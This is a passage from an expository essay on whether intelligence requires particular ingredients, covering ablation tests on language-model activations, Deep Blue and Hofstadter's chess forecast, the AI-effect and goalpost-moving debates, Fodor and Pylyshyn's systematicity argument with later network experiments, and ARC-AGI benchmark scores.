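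Models trained on old books avoid some of these problems. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, including TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, and Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Their base versions can't have read anything about language models. If one of them did well at the Delegate Game, its self-knowledge couldn't have come from descriptions of AI.

If such a model reasoned well, it would be a promising candidate for refuting the claim about situated self-models, but not the claim about competence models, because a network can learn which of its predictions are reliable as easily from text about steam engines as from text about AI.

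### Taking the self-model out

The other approach is to train a model normally and then remove the signal. If a signal lies along one direction in the network's activations, researchers can subtract whatever part of the activations points that way. In symbols,

h ← h − (h · v)v,

where h is the list of activations at some point in the network and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number is gone and the second is unchanged.

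*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how to do this with a proper control, though for a signal unrelated to self-models. The researchers found a direction associated with derailed replies and removed it at all 80 layers, since later layers can restore a signal that is missing from only one. Derailed replies fell from 21 in 50 to 9, and in a second run from 23 to 5. Because damage to any part of a network might change its behavior, the researchers also tried removing a random direction, which left 19 derailed replies in the first run and 23 in the second.

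Removing an ingredient to test whether reasoning requires it can mislead in two ways. The removal may be incomplete, so a model that still reasons well may still have the ingredient. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which studies signals associated with distress, reports that one removal method reduced the signal by only about 40%. The removal may also affect more than the ingredient. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing the direction associated with refusing requests usually lowered scores on unrelated reasoning tests, typically by 5–30% of their original value. The direction probably overlapped with others that the model uses for reasoning, so the lower scores do not show that mathematics requires the ability to refuse.

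The test is still worth running because it could give a critic the counterexample she needs. She could remove the confidence signal from a model like Gemma, but she would also need to search for copies elsewhere in the network and check that the model's decisions to answer or decline no longer correlated with its ability to answer correctly. If the model still solved science problems as well as before, the result would refute the claim that solving them requires a model of one's own competence, but only to the extent that her search had ruled out another such model.

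The opposite result wouldn't establish the defender's claim. If performance collapsed and the controls ruled out general damage, she would have shown only that this network had come to depend on the signal. To find out whether the network could learn to reason without it, researchers would have to keep the signal suppressed, train the network further and see whether its reasoning recovered. Even if it never did, a network with a different design might still reason well without the signal.

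## Chess and the AI effect

It is hard to show that a language model lacks something, because nobody designed what is inside it. The chess machines of the 1990s were easier to judge because engineers had built every part of them for a known purpose, and the rules of chess determine who wins. People had also made a claim about what chess requires that was clear enough for a machine to refute.

### What people expected of a chess machine

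In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They allowed that someone might instead find a trick that worked very well but quite differently from human thinking, as the wheel does from the leg. A machine using such a trick could play excellent chess and teach us nothing about how people think, but they saw none in sight. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

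Douglas Hofstadter made the stronger claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds, logic and self-reference. He asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought that some programs might be able to, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He argued that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", to step back from a task and look at it from outside. He thought that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

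Hofstadter speculated that a program would need general intelligence to beat anyone at chess, and he warned that his opinions might change. His claim was still easy to check, because a program that could beat everyone at chess and do nothing else would refute it.

### How Deep Blue searched

On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). The score was 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov had easily beaten an earlier version in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*) and had won a first six-game match in 1996.

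For each possible move, Deep Blue examined the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent played as well as possible. The search grows quickly with depth because a typical position has about 40 possible moves, so looking d half-moves (turns by one player) ahead means examining about 40^d positions.

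A technique called alpha-beta search avoids most of that work. Suppose the machine has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines captures the machine's queen for nothing, it can reject the move without examining the other 39 replies. If the machine always examines the best move first, the total falls to about 2 × 40^(d/2).

Feng-hsiung Hsu designed Deep Blue's search chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Deep Blue had 480 of them, and Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* gives its overall speed as 200 million positions a second, about a fifth of the sum of the chips' individual speeds.

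| Half-moves ahead | Time to check every line | Time with alpha-beta, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 seconds | Almost none |
| 8 | 9 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| 12 | 2,700 years | 41 seconds |

The 1996 machine could only produce the next move. It couldn't step back from the game. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it couldn't answer a beginner's questions, such as whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. The 1997 machine was faster and stronger but no more general, so it was a counterexample to Hofstadter's claim.

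Deep Blue's reliance on brute force doesn't matter much to the result that a program can excel at chess without being able to talk about poetry. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and examined only about 60,000 positions a second. It played far better than Deep Blue but also couldn't talk about poetry.

### Who gave up what

After the match, nobody could consistently hold all three of these statements:

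- Beating the world champion requires general intelligence.
- Deep Blue beat the world champion.
- Deep Blue didn't have general intelligence.

Hofstadter gave up the requirement, beginning in February 1996, when Deep Blue had won only one game against Kasparov, saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. Hofstadter (2001) quoted a few lines of the old forecast and called it "a little embarrassing to me now".

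He also said in 1996 that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul. His claim about music was older than Deep Blue, since he had already predicted in the list from 1979 that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as ours. He changed his opinion of chess, which he had once ranked with the arts, but he did not move the goalposts for music, so that claim has to be judged separately.

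By 2013 he was closer to indifferent. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, and he asks whether we can learn anything from the machine about how people play. His research had always been about that question, which is different from whether chess requires general intelligence.

Deep Blue's play in the second game looked so human to Kasparov that he suspected a person was helping it. He asked for the machine's records, which IBM later published. His suspicion was reasonable, since one hint from a grandmaster could have decided a game, but it did not hold up. Kasparov has since written that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

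Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, disputed the claim that Deep Blue had no intelligence. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted that his own forecast about chess had failed, but called the machine "a little bit" intelligent because it knew a great deal about an extremely narrow subject. He argued that denying it thought about chess was like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to argue that chess doesn't need thought. The two men agreed about what the machine did but not about whether to call it thinking, so another match couldn't have settled their disagreement. McDermott's answer doesn't make the 1979 forecast correct, since a little intelligence about one game isn't general intelligence.

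### An abstract thinker loses anyway

Davis came closer to protecting a claim from the evidence. After Kasparov's win in 1996, he said events had "thoroughly disproved" the forecast, but that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter right, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that even if a later program overcame this ability, the essential point would remain that a reasoner who can abstract has far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who can't.

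A result can't support a claim unless the opposite result would count against it. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for a win by Kasparov,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

Suppose Davis was 60% sure of his claim before the 1996 match and gave Kasparov an even chance of winning. If the win raised his confidence to 70%, a loss would have had to lower it to 50%, because the two must average 60%. The loss in 1997 should therefore have weakened the claim somewhat. Davis could reply that his point was never about chess and that no match could test it. He may well be right, but then Kasparov's win in 1996 didn't support it either.

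### McCarthy and the racing flies

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, changed the criterion, but he began doing so before Deep Blue existed. Just after a machine had beaten a grandmaster for the first time, using millions of times as much computation as its opponent, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business. AI researchers liked to call chess their *Drosophila*, after the fruit fly in which geneticists study heredity. A month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race.

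He wanted tournaments to admit only programs with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine. This turns the claim into one about what a program can do with a feasible amount of computation. He argued that fast hardware had let programmers abandon methods that human players use and that harder problems will require. Human players ignore unpromising moves, reject a move because it resembles one that failed elsewhere, and partition the board, analyzing the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately.

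He illustrated partitioning by imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that programs of the existing kind could not search deeply. If the wider board offered four times as many moves, a best-case search of 12 half-moves at Deep Blue's speed would take about 47 hours instead of 41 seconds. His prediction could be proved wrong, unlike most complaints about brute force.

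McCarthy also made a new necessity claim. He wrote that Go programs were weak because partitioning is "absolutely necessary for Go", where a player can have up to 361 moves to choose from. With that many moves, even computers would have to ignore most of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did ignore most moves, using a neural network to select which ones to consider. But its designers had not programmed it to partition the board. McCarthy died in 2011, but someone defending his claim today could say that the network had learned to partition by itself. They would need evidence of that from inside the network, independent of how well it plays.

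His proposed limit on computing has also held up only in part. He was right that champion-level play was possible with far less computation than Deep Blue used. But AlphaZero used an enormous amount of computation to learn the game before it played anyone. A limit of one second per move wouldn't count that computation, so anyone proposing a limit has to specify whether it includes learning.

### Where the AI effect comes from

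The best-known statement of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and people usually misquote it. Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also contains his chess forecast, as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler says in his *CV* that his actual words, from around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The two versions describe different habits. The familiar one is about which technologies people call AI. Once software for reading printed text works reliably, its users think of it as ordinary software, and they can do so without changing their minds about intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described the result in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, as an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. People usually credit McCarthy with a similar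 remark, that nobody calls a thing AI once it works. Neither observation is a claim about what reasoning requires.

Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. Taken as a definition, it makes machine intelligence impossible, because any task stops counting as intelligence once a machine performs it. Tesler was mocking this way of thinking. He attributed it to people's wish to see human intelligence as unique, which leads them to conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

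The roboticist Rodney Brooks offered another explanation in 2002. He thought that people stop being impressed by a system once they understand how it works, and then call it just a computation. On this account, a machine's success at a task lowers people's opinion of the task only because engineers can usually explain how the machine did it.

### When dropping a sign of intelligence is correct

If a task requires general intelligence, doing it is evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue's win therefore refuted both the claim that winning at chess requires general intelligence and the claim that winning is a sign of it. Hofstadter's critics can't reasonably demand that he abandon his forecast and also complain that he no longer counts chess as evidence of general intelligence.

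A person moves the goalposts if she keeps a necessity claim after a counterexample but changes what it covers without an independent reason. Hofstadter would have done this if he had said that beating anyone at chess still requires general intelligence, but that only games won with real insight count. To support the accusation, a critic needs to compare statements the same person made before and after the counterexample, and examine the reasons she gave for the change.

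The charge, as usually made, includes none of these. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), Newborn, who organized computer chess tournaments, says that "they kept upping the ante". The question was first whether a machine could play reasonable chess, then whether it could match a good player, a master, a grandmaster and finally the world champion. He says that at every stage some people insisted the programs would never get any better, and he suspects that some of them were grandmasters defending their turf.

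Those people were wrong, and Newborn's suspicion about their motives may be right. But suppose one man said in 1960 that no machine would ever beat a master, and another said in 1980 that no machine would ever beat the champion. Both forecasts failed, but "they" moved the goalposts only if we treat the two men as one person. A critic could make the same mistake about AI researchers by combining Simon's forecast of a machine champion, which was thirty years too early, with later forecasts by other people, and concluding that AI researchers always postpone the date.

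Selmer Bringsjord, a logician who works on AI, argued in *Chess Is Too Easy* (1998) that computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly and still never equal human minds, according to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* (1998). This would be a retreat only if Bringsjord had once said, as Hofstadter did, that chess needed general intelligence, but it easily sounds like one when read straight after Hofstadter's forecast.

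### When the accusation can't be refuted

Some people who accuse skeptics of always moving the goalposts leave them no way to show otherwise. If a skeptic drops chess as a sign of intelligence, they count that as another move. If she names the next test in advance, they predict that she will drop that one too. If she allowed for an exception long before, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did with their wheel analogy, they say she was preparing an excuse. If she accepts that some machine is intelligent, they say she has finally given in. To make the charge testable, accusers have to say what an honest skeptic would have done differently.

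The accusers do have a good argument left, which needs no bad faith. Imagine someone who has named ten tasks, one after another, as requiring general intelligence, and has honestly withdrawn each claim when a narrow program did the task. She never moved the goalposts, but she has a poor record of picking them. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives her eleventh claim a probability of

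(0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/12, or about 8%.

This is too harsh if the eleventh task is unlike the others, or if she has made other claims that no one has yet tested with a machine. Still, she should be less confident than she was the first time.

### Prejudice against machines

Tesler's explanation, that people want to keep intelligence for themselves, has some support. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* traces the importance of chess to an old philosophical view that reason gives humans a special place in the universe and that chess is the definitive test of reason. Science Musings' *Deep Blue vs human self-esteem* (1996) reported that most commentators were relieved when Kasparov beat Deep Blue that year. In experiments reported in 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being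 human.

None of this shows that any particular revision was wrong. A chess player may deny that Deep Blue thinks because his pride is hurt, and still be right. It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. If an audience admires a woman who multiplies large numbers in her head, then is less impressed after learning her shortcut, Brooks's explanation fits better, because no machine is involved. If people lose respect for a skill only when a machine performs it, even when they don't know how it works, that would favor Tesler's.

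In *Why the Deep Blues?*, the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier argues that whenever people imagine a computer to be intelligent, they have dropped from the subject whatever the computer misses. He says chess between people is a little like poker, because players stare each other down and project confidence. He is right that this was missing on the machine's side of Kasparov's match with Deep Blue, though Kasparov admitted that he had lost his fighting spirit. But Lanier's claim covers every case in which people think a computer intelligent, and every task has some aspect that a given machine misses. His charge against people who credit computers with intelligence is therefore as hard to refute as the charge that skeptics move the goalposts.

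Both sides have extended the argument to language models. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that these models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, and they attributed the disagreement partly to unclear definitions and partly to fear of being displaced. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in December 2025 that skeptics are often rightly accused of moving the goalposts, but that some movement is justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It hadn't, and like Hofstadter, he acknowledged that his earlier belief was wrong. He concluded that there was more to intelligence and to work than he had realized.

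## The claim that systematic thought requires symbols

Nobody could plausibly claim that Deep Blue had general intelligence hidden inside it, but this kind of claim is easier to defend for a trained neural network. If someone says that a certain kind of thinking requires symbols, and a network then does that kind of thinking, she can answer that the network must have formed symbols during training. This answer broadens what counts as a symbol, though it may also be correct.

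### Thoughts that come in families

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist could memorize the entry for "the cat is on the mat" and have no idea how to say that the mat is on the cat. Native speakers never have gaps like this in their knowledge of their own language.

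Their explanation was that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase can stand on either side of "loves", then a speaker who has learned the pattern can understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". They argued that thoughts are systematic in the same way, so thoughts must also consist of reusable parts. They made the same argument about inference, claiming that anyone who can conclude "P" from "P and Q and R" can also conclude it from "P and Q".

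They also bet that the rule holds for animals. If an animal can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, it should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They allowed exceptions for stimuli of special importance in the animal's life, such as the shape of a predator, but these exceptions are too narrow to excuse a failure with squares and triangles.

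### The dilemma

The neural networks of the 1980s consisted of simple units that excited or inhibited one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a unit standing for "John loves Mary" has connections to other units but no parts, so a network could have that unit and lack one for "Mary loves John". A researcher could always add both units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that she would then have to explain how the same pairing comes about in nature.

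McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine by rules, they are not an alternative to the language of thought theory. Similarly, a laptop's transistors implement a spreadsheet, but the physics of transistors doesn't compete with an account of how spreadsheets add up columns.

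The dilemma restates the claim that systematic thought requires symbols. "Every systematic thinker has symbols" is logically the same as "every thinker either isn't systematic or has symbols", so there is nothing suspicious about leaving opponents only these two options. But as with self-models, testing the claim requires a way to detect symbols that doesn't rely on the thinker's success.

### What "implements" has to mean

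Fodor and Pylyshyn did give criteria for what they call a Classical system. Its complex representations literally contain simpler ones as parts, and its operations depend on how those parts fit together. They meant these criteria physically, so the physical counterparts of the symbols must cause the system's behavior. A system that contains symbolic expressions but operates without using their structure doesn't qualify.

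They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The second is a network in which a unit labeled "A and B" excites a unit labeled "A". Changing the symbols on the tape changes what the first machine writes, but relabeling the units doesn't change how the network runs, because the labels are only there for the reader.

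This suggests an experiment on a network that handles both sentences about John and Mary. Researchers look for the activity that stands for John and replace it with the activity that stands for Peter. If the network then answers as if the sentence were about Peter, whether he is the lover or the beloved, it has parts of the required kind. If a network is systematic and every thorough search of this sort fails, that is evidence against the dilemma. The search could miss something, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allow a symbol to be spread across the hardware in any way. But a defender can say in advance how good a search would have to be to count against the dilemma.

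If a network's success alone counted as proof that it implemented a Classical architecture, no network could refute the dilemma, just as no robot could refute a claim about models attributed by an observer. Fodor and Pylyshyn came close to treating success as proof when they wrote that Classical architecture was the only mechanism known to produce pervasive systematicity. That inference was reasonable in 1988, but it stops being reasonable once someone proposes a second mechanism, because the earlier lack of alternatives doesn't show that the new mechanism is Classical.

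### Smolensky's vectors

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Paul Smolensky proposed a way for a network to bind things to roles. He represents each thing and each role as a list of numbers. To bind a thing to a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, an operation written ⊗. It then adds together the results for all the thing-role pairs.

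Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). Then "John loves Mary" is

John ⊗ lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary ⊗ beloved = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Sum = (4, −2, 3, 1).

The network represents "John loves Mary" as (4, −2, 3, 1) and "Mary loves John" as (4, 2, 3, −1), so it can distinguish them. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", it multiplies each half of (4, −2, 3, 1) by the lover's numbers, (1, 1), adds the products within each half, and divides by two. That gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) stands for John. The same steps with the beloved's numbers, (1, −1), give (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and (3, 1) stands for Mary.

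Smolensky denied that this merely implements a symbolic system. He thought a network that only implemented one might be faster and tolerate more hardware faults, but would be just as brittle as the symbolic system. His networks recover every part exactly until the structure exceeds their capacity, and then the parts start to interfere. Our four numbers can hold only two independent roles. If we add a place, with Paris as (2, 2) and its role as (1, 0), the network's answer for the lover becomes (2, 3), which is John plus half of Paris. An ordinary symbolic program that ran out of memory would not produce that blend, so the two accounts predict different mistakes.

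Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the sum contains no copy of John's vector (1, 2). In a Classical system, the parts are present whenever the whole is, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that absent parts can't cause anything. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still maintained that Smolensky's solution didn't work. Guarini, by contrast, concluded in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that tensor products explain systematic representation without a Classical architecture.

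Fodor and McLaughlin could easily have protected their claim by counting any recoverable part as a part, since Smolensky's network would then have counted as an implementation of symbols. They kept the strict definition instead, so they had to show that the network doesn't explain systematicity. They argued that nothing about such a network guarantees that a mind capable of one thought is also capable of a related one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already demanded that guarantee in 1988, so the objection wasn't invented to deal with Smolensky.

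### Symbols don't guarantee it either

The trouble is that symbolic systems fail the same demand, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in *Explaining Systematicity* (1997). Consider a program with three rules:

1. A sentence is a subject, then "loves", then an object.
2. "John" is a subject.
3. "Mary" is an object.

The program is Classical, since its sentences have parts and its rules operate on them. But it can produce only "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn got systematicity by also assuming that both names belong to a single category that fits either position. They cited evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. This evidence supports the assumption for people, but the assumption doesn't follow from having symbols. Defenders of networks may add a comparable assumption if defenders of symbols may add this one.

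*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that researchers had proposed a number of networks as answers to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. Phillips and Halford thought the dispute depended on how systematic people are. They compared psychological data with simulations and found that two widely used kinds of network generalized less than people did, while tensor networks overcame this limitation. The comparison gives the other half of the dilemma a standard for testing networks, though it doesn't settle what counts as an implementation.

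### A network that practiced

The clearest such comparison came much later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Lake and Baroni taught people and a network a tiny invented language whose sentences mean rows of colored circles. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" triples the circle before it. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. After 14 examples, the learner has to interpret 10 new instructions, some longer than any of the examples.

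The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no added symbolic machinery. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small problems, each with its own randomly generated grammar, so that "dax" might be a color in one and an operation in another. Because memorizing meanings was useless, the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples and combine them. They then froze its parameters and tested it on a grammar kept out of training.

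| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that required longer outputs | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. But when the network from the most systematic of ten training runs gave its single best answer instead of sampling from its possible answers, it got everything right.

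On an existing benchmark, a network had to use the verb "jump" in combinations after seeing it only by itself. The transformer's error rate was 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with Lake and Baroni's method. On two other kinds of test, which required longer outputs or new sentence structures, the error rate stayed at 100% even with their method. Lake and Baroni say that these failures concern productivity, the ability to handle ever longer and more complex expressions, more than systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already separated the two in 1988, and had rested their case on systematicity precisely because their opponents might not grant productivity, so Lake and Baroni did not invent the distinction to restrict the domain.

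Lake and Baroni's experiment provides a counterexample to the claim that standard networks can't be systematic in the way people are, at least for small invented languages. It doesn't refute the whole dilemma, because it tested behavior and didn't establish whether the trained network had symbols inside it. The result also supports part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because the same architecture succeeded or failed depending on its training, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee systematicity. Lake and Baroni add a second mechanism, practice, that can produce it. They concede that no child practices on thousands of random grammars, and that the network doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalization it hasn't practiced.

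A defender could also point out that the program that generated the grammars contained symbols. That helps explain where the network's skill came from. But the frozen network was tested without that program, so the program's symbols don't explain what the network needs while it works.

### Finding the parts

In 2025, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues applied Lake and Baroni's method to shapes on a grid in *Compositional-ARC*. A small transformer learned moves such as shifting and rotating, then carried out new combinations of them more reliably than three much larger language models of the time. *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, published the same year by Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug, suggests that special practice may not be needed. Ordinary networks learned to combine the components of a task in new ways when the researchers increased the data and network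 size, provided the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations.

They also found that when a network generalized in this way, they could read off the components of the task from a simple weighted sum of its internal activity. This is evidence, beyond the network's success at the task, that its internal states have parts. It falls short of Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, though, because information that a researcher can read off may not affect what the network does next.

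Yukang Yang and colleagues tested for that role in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave language models sequences of arbitrary words that followed a pattern, such as ABA or ABB, and asked for the word that completed the last sequence. Marcus and colleagues had used the same patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules with variables. Yang and colleagues identified components in the early layers that turn words into something like the variables A and B, others that predict the next variable in the pattern, and later ones that retrieve the word that variable stands for. When they copied the models' internal activity while processing one sequence into their processing of another, the models' answers changed as this account predicted.

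A defender of symbols can fairly count this result in her favor. She predicted a structure, and researchers looked for it and found it, though they might not have. But the result covers only one narrow skill in these models.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has defended symbols for longer than most researchers. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he accepted that a neural network might implement operations on variables, but argued against networks that lack such operations. He has since promoted neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs, and has classified several recent successful systems as neurosymbolic. Critics see this as taking credit for other people's successes, but some of those systems plainly are neurosymbolic.

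Google DeepMind calls AlphaGeometry, which it announced in 2024, a neurosymbolic system. A language model suggests a new point or line to add to a diagram, and a separate program deduces what follows by fixed rules. Trieu Trinh and colleagues reported in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* that the system solved 25 of 30 competition problems, and that the deduction program solved 14 without the language model. Its companion AlphaProof writes proofs in the formal language Lean, whose checker accepts or rejects each step. In the title of a July 2024 essay discussing both systems, Marcus called the future of AI neurosymbolic. Calling these systems a triumph of pure neural networks overlooks their symbolic parts, which is the opposite of the mistake Marcus's critics accuse him of.

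In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that language models become neurosymbolic when they write programs and run them. This claim is also about an identifiable component, the code interpreter, so researchers can switch it off to measure how much it matters. They have to keep everything else the same, because developers often switch on web search at the same time, and a model that looks up an answer hasn't shown that it needed symbols.

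These cases show that symbolic components help, but not that the tasks require them. A result from the same month suggests that one of the tasks can be done without them. OpenAI reported that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language without tools. AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry had together solved four the year before. If OpenAI's description is accurate, a system can write proofs at this level without using a proof checker.

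| Basis for calling a system neurosymbolic | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A separate symbolic program | AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof | Remove it and measure the loss |
| A tool the model may use | A language model that runs code | Switch off that tool alone |
| Structure found inside the network | The variables reported by Yang and colleagues | Transplant it and predict the new answer |
| Success at the task | A model that proves theorems without tools | Nothing to check |

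Someone could still call OpenAI's model neurosymbolic because anything able to prove theorems must be manipulating symbols. That would put it in the last row of the table. A better argument is that the model writes out its reasoning, and a written proof is a string of symbols with parts. But that alone would make every language model neurosymbolic, since they all read and write words, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask whether the structure of the text affects what the model does. Researchers can test this by changing one line halfway through the model's working, say from "n is even" to "n is odd", and checking whether the later steps change as the new line implies.

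## The ARC-AGI puzzles and their successive versions

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a test along with his claim about intelligence, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn left others to devise a test for their claim about symbols. Chollet's test has since had two replacements, and a third is due in 2027, so some people say the goalposts keep moving.

### Skill that developers can buy

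Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He considered skill itself an unreliable measure, because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two programs learn a new card game until each wins 60% of the time, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, unless its programmers had built the winning strategy into it. A fair comparison has to account for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, how unfamiliar the task was, and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

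So a machine can't prove its intelligence by being good at chess or any other single task, and Chollet thought that people who complain of the AI effect had missed this. He made one exception, for a task that consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was an attempt to build such a task.

Two claims connected with the puzzles could be false, unlike a definition. The first is that solving them requires efficient learning, so memorization isn't enough. The second is about language models. In a passage quoted in *Merry Christmas from OpenAI*, Chollet wrote that these models have more than enough knowledge, in the form of reusable functions, but had long lacked the ability to recombine those functions into a new program for a new task. If so, a larger model with more knowledge would still fail the puzzles.

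### A sample puzzle

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. Each puzzle consists of two to six pairs of small colored grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simple puzzle of this kind, with letters for colors and dots for empty cells:

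```
   Example 1          Example 2          Test
   in       out       in       out       in       answer
   . R .    . . .     B . .    . . .     G . .    . . .
   . . .    . . .     . . Y    . . .     Y . .    G . .
   . . B    . R B     . . .    B . Y     . . R    Y . R
```

Both examples fit the rule that colored squares fall to the bottom. They also fit the rule that the bottom row copies the color in each column. But the left column of the test grid contains two colors, and only the falling rule gives both a place, assuming that solid objects stack. Chollet designed the puzzles to rely on this kind of knowledge, which he considered close to innate, so that people and machines could compete fairly.

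### Scores and costs

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the tests and offers prizes for beating them. Each version is meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

| Version | Released | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | OpenAI's o3: 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation (December 2024) | Claude Opus 5: 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best competition entry of 2025: 24% | Claude Opus 5: 90.4% (July 2026) |
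| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch: about 0.5% | Claude Opus 5: 30.16% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it was a response to systems that had beaten the first version by using more computation. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article for the news site Paktechstan, that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in the 2026 competition, with a top score of 91.25%.

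The cost of solving the puzzles fell as scores rose. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison noted that running o3 at its cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. If cost rose in proportion to computation, the expensive setting cost about $2,900 a puzzle. By September 2026, Cognizant could train a specialized network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and solve about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles in a little over four hours on one graphics chip.

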